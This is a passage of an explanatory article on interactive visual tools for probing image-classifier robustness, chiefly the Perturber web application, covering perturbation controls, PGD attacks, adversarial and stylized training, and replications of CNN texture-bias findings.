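# Interactive Visual Tools for Inspecting Neural Network Robustness

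## Robustness, perturbations and what a network shows inside

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its robustness is how well its predictions hold when the picture changes in ways that should not change the answer, such as when a dog turns its head, the lawn behind it becomes a street, or the image blurs slightly. Researchers mostly measure robustness in bulk, with scripts that alter thousands of images and count the errors. A smaller group of tools lets a person make one deliberate change to an input (a perturbation), often by dragging a slider, and watch the model's predictions and some of its internal activity change on the same screen. These tools belong to visual analytics, in which a person reasons using interactive displays linked to computation. The best-documented such tool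 for robustness is Perturber, a web application that feeds an adjustable 3D scene to image classifiers.

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) introduces Perturber with the example of a rendered dog. The user removes the dog's texture, leaving a smooth, dog-shaped surface, and two versions of one network receive the same image. The top prediction of the standard model, which was trained on ordinary photographs, is now "piggy bank", while that of the adversarially trained model, which was trained on images altered to mislead it, is "Siberian Husky", a breed with white fur. Two units in the standard model that normally respond to dogs also respond more weakly without the texture.

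Anyone watching would reasonably guess that the standard model relies on fur and that the other model relies more on outline, but this guess is based on one dog that the tool's designers chose. Judging it requires some knowledge of what the numbers and pictures on the screen represent.

### From pixels to probabilities

Both models are versions of Inception-V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) from 2015. The standard model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, 90 of which are dog breeds.

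A CNN receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and 0 over a uniform patch, so this filter responds to vertical edges. Training sets the weights of thousands of other filters. The network applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum to get the filter's activation at that position.

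The next layer runs filters over the previous layer's activations, so later filters can respond to combinations of what earlier ones detected. In Inception-V1, many early filters respond to edges in a particular direction, and some later ones respond to dog heads or car windows. Papers on these tools call a filter a neuron or a unit.

At the end the network condenses the last activations into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

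$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and removing a dog's texture lowers the dog logit from 2.0 to 0.5 but leaves the other two logits unchanged. These numbers are invented.

| Class | Logit, textured | Probability, textured | Logit, untextured | Probability, untextured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 66.5% | 0.5 | 30.7% |
| Piggy bank | 1.0 | 24.5% | 1.0 | 50.6% |
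| Cat | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.0 | 18.6% |

The piggy bank's probability doubles although its logit stays the same. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that the smooth surface had activated a piggy-bank detector, when the network had only lost evidence for "dog". Probabilities also hide any change that lowers all three logits by the same amount. Perturber lets the user switch between logits and probabilities for this sort of reason, since each can hide something that the other shows.

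A long list of classes can also make the top label misleading. With 90 dog breeds available, a network could spread half its probability over dozens of them and still rank "piggy bank" first at ten percent. The top label would then be wrong even though the network gave dogs far more probability in total. In the opening case, the weaker response of the dog-related units suggests a real loss of dog evidence, but the top label alone could not establish that.

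### Two pictures of a unit

An activation map shows where in the input a learned filter responds, and how strongly. Because the filter is applied at every position, its activations form a coarse image that the tool only has to colour. Perturber colours strong positive responses red and negative ones blue. When the user rotates a textured race car, the activations of units that respond to stripes in one orientation weaken, while those of other units strengthen.

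An activation map shows where in an image a unit responds, but not how that response affects the classification. A unit can respond strongly to a dog's muzzle and contribute almost nothing to the winning class, because the layers above give it little weight or because other units cancel it. Other methods, such as gradient-based saliency maps, link regions of the image to a chosen class. They require a backward computation through the network, which Sietzen and colleagues considered too slow for a display that must keep up with a moving slider. Each activation map also covers only one unit, and a network of this size has thousands, so someone must choose which few to show.

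Nor does the map tell what the unit responds *to*. For that, tools use feature visualization: a synthetic image optimized to excite one unit strongly. If $a_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $x$, the aim is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} a_k(x)$$

The procedure usually starts from noise. It computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. A constraint keeps the image from turning into high-frequency noise. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The resulting image may look like a field of curves, a snout or a wheel.

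People easily read too much into feature visualizations. A feature visualization does not depend on the model's current input, so it cannot explain why the model mistook a particular dog for a piggy bank. It shows what activates a unit extremely strongly and omits other things that may activate it more mildly. It also depends on how it is computed. For every unit, Sietzen and colleagues computed one version by adjusting pixels directly and another by adjusting the frequencies that make up the image. The frequency version looks more natural, but the pixel version makes differences between models easier to see, so how similar two models look inside depends partly on which version the viewer sees.

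### Natural changes and computed attacks

Most of the changes a user can make to a scene in Perturber, such as moving the camera, changing the background or defocusing the lens, could also occur in photographs without anyone intending harm. These natural changes are usually visible, and making them doesn't require access to the model.

An adversarial attack is a small input change computed to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker typically uses the model's own gradients, that is, how its error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and adds up thousands of changes too slight for a person to notice. Norton and Qi (2017), in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, which presents a teaching tool for such attacks, define a targeted attack as a search for the nearest image that the classifier $f$ puts into a chosen class $y_t$:

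$$x' = \arg\min_{s} \{\, \|x - s\| : f(s) = y_t \,\}$$

An attacker might want the network to classify a handwritten 6 as a 5. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class is enough, and the condition becomes $f(s) \neq f(x)$.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

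The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. In an image of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, adding 0.01 to each number gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 1. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size of 1, a hundred times larger. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 therefore includes the first change but not the second, while any L2 limit includes both or neither.

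Neither measure closely reflects how different two pictures look to people. Turning a patterned object by a few degrees can change many pixels by large amounts, far beyond any limit an attacker would call small, yet a viewer would hardly notice. Resistance to small computed changes is therefore a separate property from resistance to a new viewpoint or background, and a model may have one without the other.

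### Projected gradient descent

The attack built into Perturber is projected gradient descent (PGD). Where Norton and Qi's definition looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, PGD fixes the permitted size, $\varepsilon$, and looks for the most damaging change within it. In its L-infinity form each step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

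Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one entry per number in the image, and its sign tells whether raising that number would raise the loss. Every number moves by the step length $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps getting the same sign goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

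In the L2 form, each step follows the gradient, scaled to length $\alpha$, and the projection scales the whole change down to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it is longer. A targeted attack steps against the gradient of the loss for the class the attacker wants, to lower that loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single L-infinity step of size $\varepsilon$, while PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step and so can follow a curved loss surface.

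*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, and says its inventors argued that it can find the worst-case change within the permitted size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) claim somewhat less in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, but concede that isolated points with far higher loss may exist. A model that survives PGD has passed a hard test, but this does not prove that no permitted change can fool it.

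### Training against a weakness

The same group turned the attack into a method of training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has done the worst that the rules permit:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, such as all those with an L-infinity size of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. In practice, the computer alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

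Mądry and colleagues report that their network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks in their tests. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. The attraction of their formula is that if training drives the inner maximum close to zero, no change in $S$ can fool the network. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$, so it does not extend to a dog on an unfamiliar street, for example. Mądry and colleagues leave fuller notions of what looks similar to a person to future research.

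Perturber offers a second robust network for comparison, trained on Stylized-ImageNet rather than on adversarial examples. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced this dataset in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to make texture useless for classification. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept the original label. A lemur, for example, keeps its outline but takes on the brushwork of a landscape. Because the brushwork is unrelated to the label, a network can only reach a low loss by using other features.

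Repainting the images removed the texture clue. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to contain much shape. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 10.0% of the repainted ones. Training on the repainted images made ResNet-50, an unrestricted network, rely more on shape. The researchers tested it on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 22% to 81%.

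Training on stylized images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Accuracy rose to 76.7% when Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of image and finished with ordinary ones, but finishing this way can undo the shift from texture to shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) took a network trained only on stylized images and trained it further on ordinary ones, after which its classifications followed texture 79.7% of the time.

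Perturber's two robust models were trained in the opposite order, first on ordinary images and then on altered ones. Sietzen and colleagues started both from the standard Inception-V1 weights, then trained one for about 50,000 steps on adversarial images and the other for about 90,000 steps on stylized images. The percentages above come from a different architecture with a different training history, so they indicate the direction in which Perturber's Stylized-ImageNet model should have moved, but they don't measure that model.

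*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* also found that training on attacked images makes networks rely more on shape, even though the images are not repainted. This fits the Siberian Husky example, because a model that relies more on outline has more information left to use once the fur is gone.

### Why experts wanted a live tool

Researchers knew many ways to make a CNN fail before Perturber existed, but the machine-learning experts who worked with Sietzen and colleagues complained about the labour involved. To compare two models, they would write a script that altered a set of images, logged every prediction and tabulated the results. They said such an experiment took several hours to set up, including a tedious search for suitable settings. When setup takes that long, people test the hypotheses they already hold and seldom try something on a whim.

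Scripted tests have another problem that faster scripts would not solve. Measuring accuracy requires a correct label, and people would not agree on one for some altered images. If an image of a dog is gradually morphed into a cat, at some point it stops being a dog, but no file records where. A script can log the setting at which the prediction changes, but it cannot determine whether the change came too early unless somebody first collects judgements from human viewers. With a live tool, the person moving the slider can make that judgement immediately. However, it is only one person's judgement, made by someone who can already see the model's answer, so it is more useful for spotting possible problems than for confirming them.

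Sietzen and colleagues hypothesize that instant feedback would help researchers form ideas about weaknesses faster and build a better intuition for them. The estimate of several hours comes from the experts themselves, some of whom were partners in the design.

People had been changing a model's inputs and watching it respond for several years by then. In 2015 Adam Harley published a web page where visitors draw a digit and see how every unit of a small digit-recognition network responds. The DeepVis Toolbox, from the same year, showed a CNN's activations live as a person moved things in front of a webcam. Prospector (2016) and the What-If Tool (2020) applied the same kind of probing to tabular data, letting users change one value in a record and see how the prediction changes.

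Norton and Qi's Adversarial-Playground (2017) comes closest of these tools to testing robustness. The user picks a handwritten digit and an attack, sets the attack's strength with a slider, and chooses a target class if the attack needs one. The tool shows the original and altered digits side by side, each above a bar chart of the likelihood the network assigns to each of the ten digits. The main obstacle was the wait for results. Norton and Qi cut the average response time from 4.8 to 3.3 seconds by drawing the pictures in the user's browser instead of on the server, and they also devised a faster variant of one of the attacks. The tool shows only the network's inputs and outputs, not the layers between them. Perturber combined a continuously adjustable scene with a view of the intermediate layers, using a network that handles photographs of animals and vehicles.

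Researchers have studied what such tools can reveal about a model in several ways. Designers have used the tools to reproduce weaknesses already described in the literature, and experts have looked for new ones in recorded sessions. Measurements on other networks and images have tested what those experts saw, and separate research groups have run their own experiments on the same weaknesses. Other evidence comes from case studies with tools built for attacks, text and graphs, and from experiments on people who read the displays. Reproducing a known weakness can show that a tool makes it visible. Measurements are needed to determine whether an effect seen on one rendered dog holds for other dogs, and experiments on users are needed to determine whether they draw the right conclusion from a display.

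## How a live perturbation tool works

Perturber grew out of constant discussions between visualization researchers and machine-learning experts who study how networks fail. They identified four requirements for the tool. First, it should offer many ways to change the input and let users combine them freely. Second, it should show the hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the class scores, because users can see from the predictions that a model has failed, but not why. Third, it should respond instantly. Fourth, it should show a standard model next to a more robust version, so that users can check whether the robust version withstands changes in general or only the kind it was trained on.

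These requirements conflict because a display that keeps up with a moving slider has a fraction of a second for each update, and every extra model or picture of a hidden layer uses up part of that time. Sietzen and colleagues usually favoured speed, which led to several of the tool's limits.

### One movement of a slider

The screen shows the 3D scene on the left with the sliders below it, the selected neurons in the middle, and the predictions on the right. A user can, for example, drag the slider for the dog's texture halfway down.

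Three.js, a programming library for 3D graphics, redraws the scene as a flat picture. The dog is a mesh of small triangles with an image of fur wrapped around it. For each pixel, the renderer finds which part of the surface the camera sees and computes a colour from the fur image and the light. With the slider halfway down, the fur pattern is still visible but fainter.

Some changes, such as removing colour, apply to this flat picture rather than to the scene. Each one runs as a shader, a small program that the graphics processor (GPU) carries out on many pixels at once. Each shader works on the output of the one before, so the order can matter. For example, if one shader cuts the picture into patches and rearranges them, blurring afterwards softens the seams, while blurring beforehand leaves them sharp. A CNN has many filters that respond to sharp edges, so its predictions for the two pictures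 may differ.

TensorFlow.js, a library that runs neural networks in a web browser, then passes the finished picture through Inception-V1. This step is inference, in which the network computes its outputs without changing its weights. If the user has selected two models, both receive the same picture, so any difference between their outputs comes from the models.

Finally, the browser redraws the panels. It shows the activations of the selected neurons as coloured maps and lists the five highest-scoring classes with their logits or probabilities. Next to each model's top class, Perturber shows an example photograph, always the first of that class in ImageNet's validation set. The photograph depends only on the predicted class, so if it happens to resemble the rendered dog, a user may wrongly think the resemblance explains the model's prediction.

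The whole cycle runs on the user's own computer, so users never wait for a server while using the tool. However, its speed depends on their graphics processor.

### Why the input is a 3D scene

In a rendered scene, the user can turn a dog around and keep everything else the same, so a change in the model's prediction can be traced to the turn. A second photograph of the same dog from behind would also differ in light, background and probably the dog's posture, and any of these could have changed the prediction.

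The user can also combine changes to see whether they interact. Suppose that turning the dog lowers the dog logit by 1, a new background also lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 4 (again, invented numbers). Two of those four points come from the interaction, and testing one change at a time would miss them. Perturber has more than 20 adjustable factors, which makes at least 190 pairs, each with many possible slider settings. A user will try only a small part of this space, and the tool has no feature for suggesting where to look. Sietzen and colleagues would like to add one, but they note that the usual methods need heavy computation, which would slow the display down.

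The drawback of this control is that the network receives computer graphics instead of photographs, though Sietzen and colleagues consider the difference small enough for exploration.

The tool's designers chose a dog as the main object because the standard model distinguishes so many dog breeds. It has numerous neurons for snouts, fur, ears and head direction, so a dog activates many neurons that the tool can display. They added a vehicle because its features are very different and researchers often use vehicles in such studies. Users can also upload their own 3D models to check whether something they noticed on the dog also happens with another object.

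### Seven groups of changes

Sietzen and colleagues sort the adjustable factors into seven groups: geometry, scene, shape, colour, frequency, spatial and adversarial.

The geometry controls move the camera. The user can circle the object, zoom in until the frame cuts part of it off, shift the view sideways, or roll the camera so that the picture tilts. Circling and rolling are both rotations, but they test different things. Rolling only rotates the picture, which a script can do to any photograph, while circling reveals some surfaces and hides others, which requires more than a single photograph.

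The scene controls let a user swap, blur or desaturate the background image, and reduce the influence of the lighting or the texture on the object. Together these sliders can produce a silhouette, a dark dog shape on a plain background, so that the outline is nearly the only information left for the network to use.

With the shape controls, a user can morph the dog into a cat, or the fire engine into a race car. Texture has a separate slider, so a user can also put cat fur on a dog's body. Geirhos and colleagues created the same conflict between shape and texture in a fixed image of a cat with elephant skin. In Perturber, the user can stop at any mixture, such as 30% of the way to a cat in shape and 70% in texture, and look for the point where the prediction changes.

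The colour controls act on the flat picture. They darken it towards black, shift its hues or change its saturation. This group also has a text field in which users can write their own shader code, with one parameter that a slider controls. The code already in the field adjusts contrast. A common formula for this, with colour values $c$ between 0 and 1 and the slider at $s$, is

$$c' = 0.5 + s\,(c - 0.5)$$

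At $s = 0.5$, a bright value of 0.9 drops to 0.7 and a dark value of 0.1 rises to 0.3. Anyone who can write such a line can add a change the designers did not think of.

The frequency controls separate broad, gradual variations in brightness (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). The method is a Laplacian decomposition. In its simplest form, the program blurs the picture $I$ to get a smooth version $B$, treats what the blur removed, $I - B$, as the fine detail, and adds the two back together with adjustable weights:

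$$I' = w_{\text{low}}\, B + w_{\text{high}}\,(I - B)$$

If a row of pixels alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, a sufficiently wide blur turns them all into about 0.5, and the fine detail is the remaining −0.1 or +0.1. Setting $w_{\text{high}}$ to 0 removes this detail and leaves an even grey, while setting it to 2 doubles it, so the pixels alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. Sietzen and colleagues included these controls so that users could investigate an earlier finding that adversarially trained networks withstand changes to fine detail but are very sensitive to low-frequency changes.

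The spatial control divides the image into a grid of $k \times k$ cells and shuffles them randomly. Inception-V1 normally takes 224 by 224 pixel images, so $k = 4$ gives 16 cells of 56 pixels a side. Shuffling preserves much of the dog's fur within the cells but breaks up its outline. The results are harder to interpret because the cuts add straight edges that were not in the scene, and because the arrangement varies between shuffles. One shuffle may leave two halves of the face side by side while the next separates them, so a user who tries only one shuffle at each grid size may mistake the effect of a particular arrangement for a threshold in grid size.

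The adversarial group contains the PGD attack, and it is the only group that cannot respond live.

### Attacks one step at a time

For the other six groups, an update requires the computer to draw the scene and run the network forwards. PGD also needs the gradient of the loss, so the computer must work backwards through the whole network. The user chooses which model to attack, sets the size limit $\varepsilon$ and the measure of size (L2 or L-infinity), and either names a target class or chooses to suppress the original prediction. Each button press performs one PGD step of length $\varepsilon/8$. The first step typically takes around 10 seconds on a powerful consumer PC because the program must compute the gradient function for the current image.

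In the L-infinity form with $\varepsilon = 0.04$, one press changes each pixel value by at most 0.005. A value reaches the limit only after eight presses that all push it the same way, and values whose gradients change sign along the way end up closer to where they began. A casual user who presses once and sees no change in the prediction may not realize that the attack was only an eighth of the permitted size.

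Once the attack $\delta$ exists, Perturber lays it over the image, and a slider sets its strength $\lambda$:

$$x_{\lambda} = x + \lambda\,\delta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

This slider does respond live, because moving it requires only an addition and a forward pass. The user can also fade out the original image to see the attack alone.

Fading an attack is different from computing a weaker one. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the change is half as large, but PGD did not search for the most damaging change of that size. If the prediction flips at $\lambda = 0.5$, a different, smaller change might also flip it. The slider position where the prediction flips therefore gives an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the model.

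The attack is also specific to one view of the scene. If the user then turns the dog, the old $\delta$ no longer fits the new pixels. The prediction may recover only because of this mismatch, and the user would have to compute a new attack to check whether the model is still vulnerable.

Comparing two models under attack needs similar care. Both models receive the same attacked image, but the attack was computed from the gradients of only one. If that was the standard model, the attack targets its weaknesses, and the adversarially trained model may perform better for that reason. A fair comparison computes a separate attack against each model, which doubles the wait.

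### Looking inside at full speed

The same cost of working backwards shaped the display of the hidden layers. Sietzen and colleagues first experimented with Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based saliency method. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps $A^k$ of one layer and gives each a weight, which is the average effect that a small increase in the map would have on the class's logit $z_c$:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

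$N$ is the number of positions in the map, and $M$ is the picture that the user sees. Suppose that at one position, one unit has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2. The Grad-CAM value there is 2, which comes entirely from the second unit. An activation map of the first unit would be bright at that position, even though the unit has, to a first approximation, no effect on the class.

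The derivatives in the formula require a backward pass for every new image, so Sietzen and colleagues used activation maps instead. These maps aren't linked to the prediction, but they let the display update as the user moves the slider.

Speed and screen space also limit how many neurons can appear. Perturber's drop-down menus offer groups of one to about 70 neurons. Many of the groups come from the Circuits project, whose researchers had sorted Inception-V1's neurons into families with a recognizable meaning. Sietzen and colleagues added groups related to dogs, cats, race cars and fire engines, which they found with Summit, another visualization tool.

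These menus make the display readable, but they also limit what a user can discover. The tool has feature visualizations for 5,808 neurons, so even a group of 70 covers only about 1.2% of them. The groups reflect what people had already recognized in the network, so if removing the dog's texture most affects a unit that nobody has labelled, the user won't see it. Sietzen and colleagues acknowledge that finding neurons that respond strongly to a given perturbation can take a long time, and they planned to look for other ways of choosing which ones to display.

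Feature visualizations take too long to compute live, but since they don't depend on the scene, Sietzen and colleagues could compute them all beforehand. The 5,808 neurons are in the first three convolutional layers and at the ends of the nine "mixed" blocks, which apply filters of several sizes in parallel. Each neuron has two visualizations per model, one for each method of computing them.

Sietzen and colleagues also saved 17 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during adversarial training and seven during training on Stylized-ImageNet, so that users could follow how a model developed. With the standard model, that makes 25 sets of weights and 25 × 5,808 × 2, or about 290,000, images, close to the roughly 300,000 they report. Generating the images took around a month on a machine with two consumer graphics cards, or about nine seconds per image.

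### Keeping two models comparable

Comparing two models side by side only makes sense if the user can tell which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. Networks trained from different random starting weights don't have this correspondence. Unit 222 of a given layer might respond to curves in one network and to fur in another, because training doesn't tie a feature to a particular unit number.

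Sietzen and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network that already works. Both robust models began as copies of the standard model, so unit 222 started with the same role in all three, and the researchers assume that it kept a similar one. They describe the shared start as necessary to guarantee the match, but "guarantee" seems too strong, since they left every layer free to change. Their pictures of unit 222 in one middle layer differ noticeably between the three models. A weaker response in a robust model could therefore mean that the scene contains less of the feature the unit responds to, or that the unit now responds to something slightly different. Users can look through the saved checkpoints to see whether a unit's visualization changed gradually or turned into something else.

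The shared start also limits which models Perturber can compare neuron by neuron. A robust network trained separately from scratch might be stronger, but its neurons would not line up with those of the standard model. Perturber could still show the two models' predictions side by side, which may be enough for a user who only wants to know which model fails first.

Sietzen and colleagues stopped training the fine-tuned models when the top-5 training error reached around 0.5, so the correct class was missing from the five highest predictions for about half of the training images. Those images were difficult because an attack or a new painting style had altered them, but a model with that error rate may still mislabel a rendered fire engine because it is a weak classifier, regardless of what the user has done to the scene. Before attributing an error to a perturbation, a careful user would check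 that the model classifies the unperturbed scene correctly and by a comfortable margin.

### Frame rates and stutter

Sietzen and colleagues tested whether the display was live by measuring its frame rate while the camera circled the object continuously. They used a 2018 13-inch MacBook Pro with integrated Intel graphics and an Aorus gaming notebook with a powerful Nvidia graphics card. On each computer, they tested the activation maps alone and then with the predictions, for one model and for two.

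Perturber ran at 5 frames per second on the MacBook when comparing the predictions of two models, and at more than 40 on the gaming notebook when showing the activations of one, according to Sietzen's *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness*, a summary of his thesis on the tool. An update therefore took about 200 milliseconds in the first case and less than 25 in the second. The computer, the number of models and the information displayed all differed, so these figures don't show how much each one affected the speed.

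The frame rate affects what a user can find. Suppose someone turns the dog through 90 degrees in one second, and the model fails only between 40 and 50 degrees. At 5 frames per second the views are 18 degrees apart, so the display jumps from 36 to 54 degrees and never shows the failure. At 40 frames per second about four frames show the failure, but they pass in a tenth of a second, so a person could easily miss them. Moving the slider slowly helps on any machine.

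The prediction view was the bottleneck. It took more time than four live activation maps, probably because the computer has to run more of the network. A map for a neuron in the layer called mixed4a, the third of the nine mixed blocks, requires only the layers up to that point, while a logit also requires the six remaining blocks and the final classification step. Showing predictions for a second model adds another complete run. Users with slower computers can switch views off, but without the predictions they can't see whether the model gets the answer right.

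The browser runs the network's computation on the graphics processor (GPU) and then has to fetch the results. It can fetch them synchronously, which blocks the page until they arrive, or asynchronously, which lets the page keep running and show them when they are ready.

Perturber fetches predictions and activation maps synchronously, so each one on the screen belongs to the picture next to it, though the whole display stutters on a slow machine. Asynchronous fetching would let the dog turn smoothly, but the predictions would lag behind. At the speeds in the example above, a delay of 200 milliseconds would place the prediction for one view under a picture that had already turned 18 degrees further. The user would blame the wrong angle for a failure, or see the label change after the movement that caused it had ended. Synchronous fetching therefore seems the right choice for a tool meant to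 connect a change with its effect.

### Mixing, pruning and the limits of the tool

The thesis version of Perturber also lets users alter the networks through layer mixing and pruning. Layer mixing combines layers from different models into one network, such as early layers from the adversarially trained model and late layers from the standard one. This can plausibly work because the models share starting weights. Each layer depends on its input features being in a particular arrangement, and a layer from an unrelated network would arrange them differently. If a hybrid with robust early layers resists an attack and the reverse hybrid does not, the early layers are probably responsible for much of the resistance. Working with the tool led Sietzen to a training recipe that reuses adversarially trained early layers.

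Pruning removes parts of a trained network, so users can test whether a neuron that responds to an input also affects the prediction. If removing a neuron makes the dog prediction collapse, the network was relying on that neuron in some way. The test is imperfect because the later layers learned to work with the neuron in place, and removing it may disturb them in ways that have little to do with dogs.

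The most serious practical limit is the choice of models. Sietzen and colleagues expect their approach to work with any CNN, but the version they describe supports only models built on Inception-V1. Researchers who want to examine their own network would have to adapt it to run in the browser, choose meaningful groups of neurons and compute new feature visualizations. At the rate Sietzen and colleagues report, a complete set for one model with 5,808 neurons takes about 29 hours on their machine, or half that with only one version per neuron. Researchers would also have to fine-tune a matching robust model. With batches of 128 images, the 50,000 steps of adversarial training required the computer to process 6.4 million images, attacking each one first.

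The prediction display is easier to extend to other models than the internal views are, because the same sliders could work with a model whose owner provides only its predictions. For models that produce images, such as those that mark the road and the pedestrians in a street scene, Sietzen and colleagues suggest replacing the list of classes with a continuously updated picture of the model's output.

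The tool also has only four built-in objects: a dog, a cat, a fire engine and a race car. It can morph only between the dog and the cat, or between the fire engine and the race car. Users can upload more models, but the prepared groups of neurons still relate mainly to these four objects.

Sietzen and colleagues' publication page at TU Wien, the Vienna university where they developed much of the tool, links to an online version of Perturber. It is unclear whether that version still runs. Perturber does all its live computation in the browser, so keeping it available mainly requires hosting its files, but changes in browsers and graphics software can still break an old web application.

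## Demonstrations that replay known weaknesses

Sietzen and colleagues first tried Perturber on weaknesses that other researchers had already published, as a sanity check. If the expected failure appears, then probably the network's weights loaded correctly, the images reach it in the right format, and rendered objects are close enough to photographed ones. If it doesn't appear, either the tool has a fault or the published finding doesn't extend to rendered scenes. A successful replay shows nothing new about the network, because the weakness was already known.

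The main scenario for Perturber concerns texture bias, the claim that CNNs trained on ImageNet classify objects more by surface pattern than by shape. The aims were to learn whether someone could have discovered this bias with the tool and whether the Stylized-ImageNet model overcomes it. The first aim requires much more than a sanity check.

### Cat fur on a dog

The scenario starts with a grid of rendered animals that morph from dog to cat, in shape along one axis and in texture along the other. Changing the texture makes the standard model name a cat breed, even when the body is still entirely a dog's, but changing the shape alone never does. For this step, Sietzen and colleagues show only the standard model's predictions, without any neurons.

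ImageNet has far more dog breeds than cat breeds, so the model's failure to name a cat when only the shape changes is weak evidence. Its switch to a cat breed when the fur is changed to a cat's is stronger evidence, because it predicted a cat label even though there are fewer of them.

The grid replays an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues that used cue-conflict pictures such as the cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four CNNs sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and GoogLeNet chose it 31.2% of the time. Perturber's standard model has the same architecture as GoogLeNet, which is also called Inception-V1.

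One more scene adds little evidence of the bias, as a rough calculation from these figures shows. Suppose someone picks a single conflict picture at random and the network classifies it by texture. This happens about 69% of the time if the network has the published bias and 50% of the time if it favours neither cue. The observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the bias by 0.69/0.50, or about 1.4. It adds even less if the person chose the picture because it shows the effect.

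### Shuffling the picture

Next, Sietzen and colleagues cut the dog scene into a grid and shuffled the squares. The standard model still named a dog breed with grids as fine as 7 × 7, where each square is 32 pixels wide. They also followed one neuron in the layer mixed4b that responds strongly to dog faces looking left. In the shuffled pictures, it kept responding to squares that contained parts of the face or textured parts of the body. It responded most to strong contrasts around the mouth and did not respond to the ears. Sietzen and colleagues conclude that shape has very little influence on the prediction. Shuffling disturbed the Stylized-ImageNet model more, as expected of a model that relies less on texture.

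They describe this step as a replication of Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Zhang and Zhu trained ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, then cut every test photograph into a 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 grid of patches and shuffled the patches. They scored each network only on the photographs it had classified correctly before the shuffling, so that its existing errors would not make it look more fragile. In most of their experiments, shuffling hurt the adversarially trained networks more than the normal ones. With the 8 × 8 grid, all the networks did about equally badly, probably because too little information remained.

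They also ran the opposite test, repainting the photographs to change the texture but keep the shape. This table gives the percentage of previously recognized photographs that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Repainted Caltech-256 | Repainted Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Undertrained | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Adversarially trained (nine versions) | 19.8–22.5% | 15.1–21.1% |

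Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so as a control, Zhang and Zhu stopped training another network early to give it similarly low accuracy. This undertrained network did no better than the normal network on repainted pictures, so low accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't explain the adversarially trained networks' advantage. That advantage is clear on Tiny ImageNet but only three to six points on Caltech-256.

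In another test of the same kind, they pushed every pixel value $v$, between 0 and 1, towards black or white:

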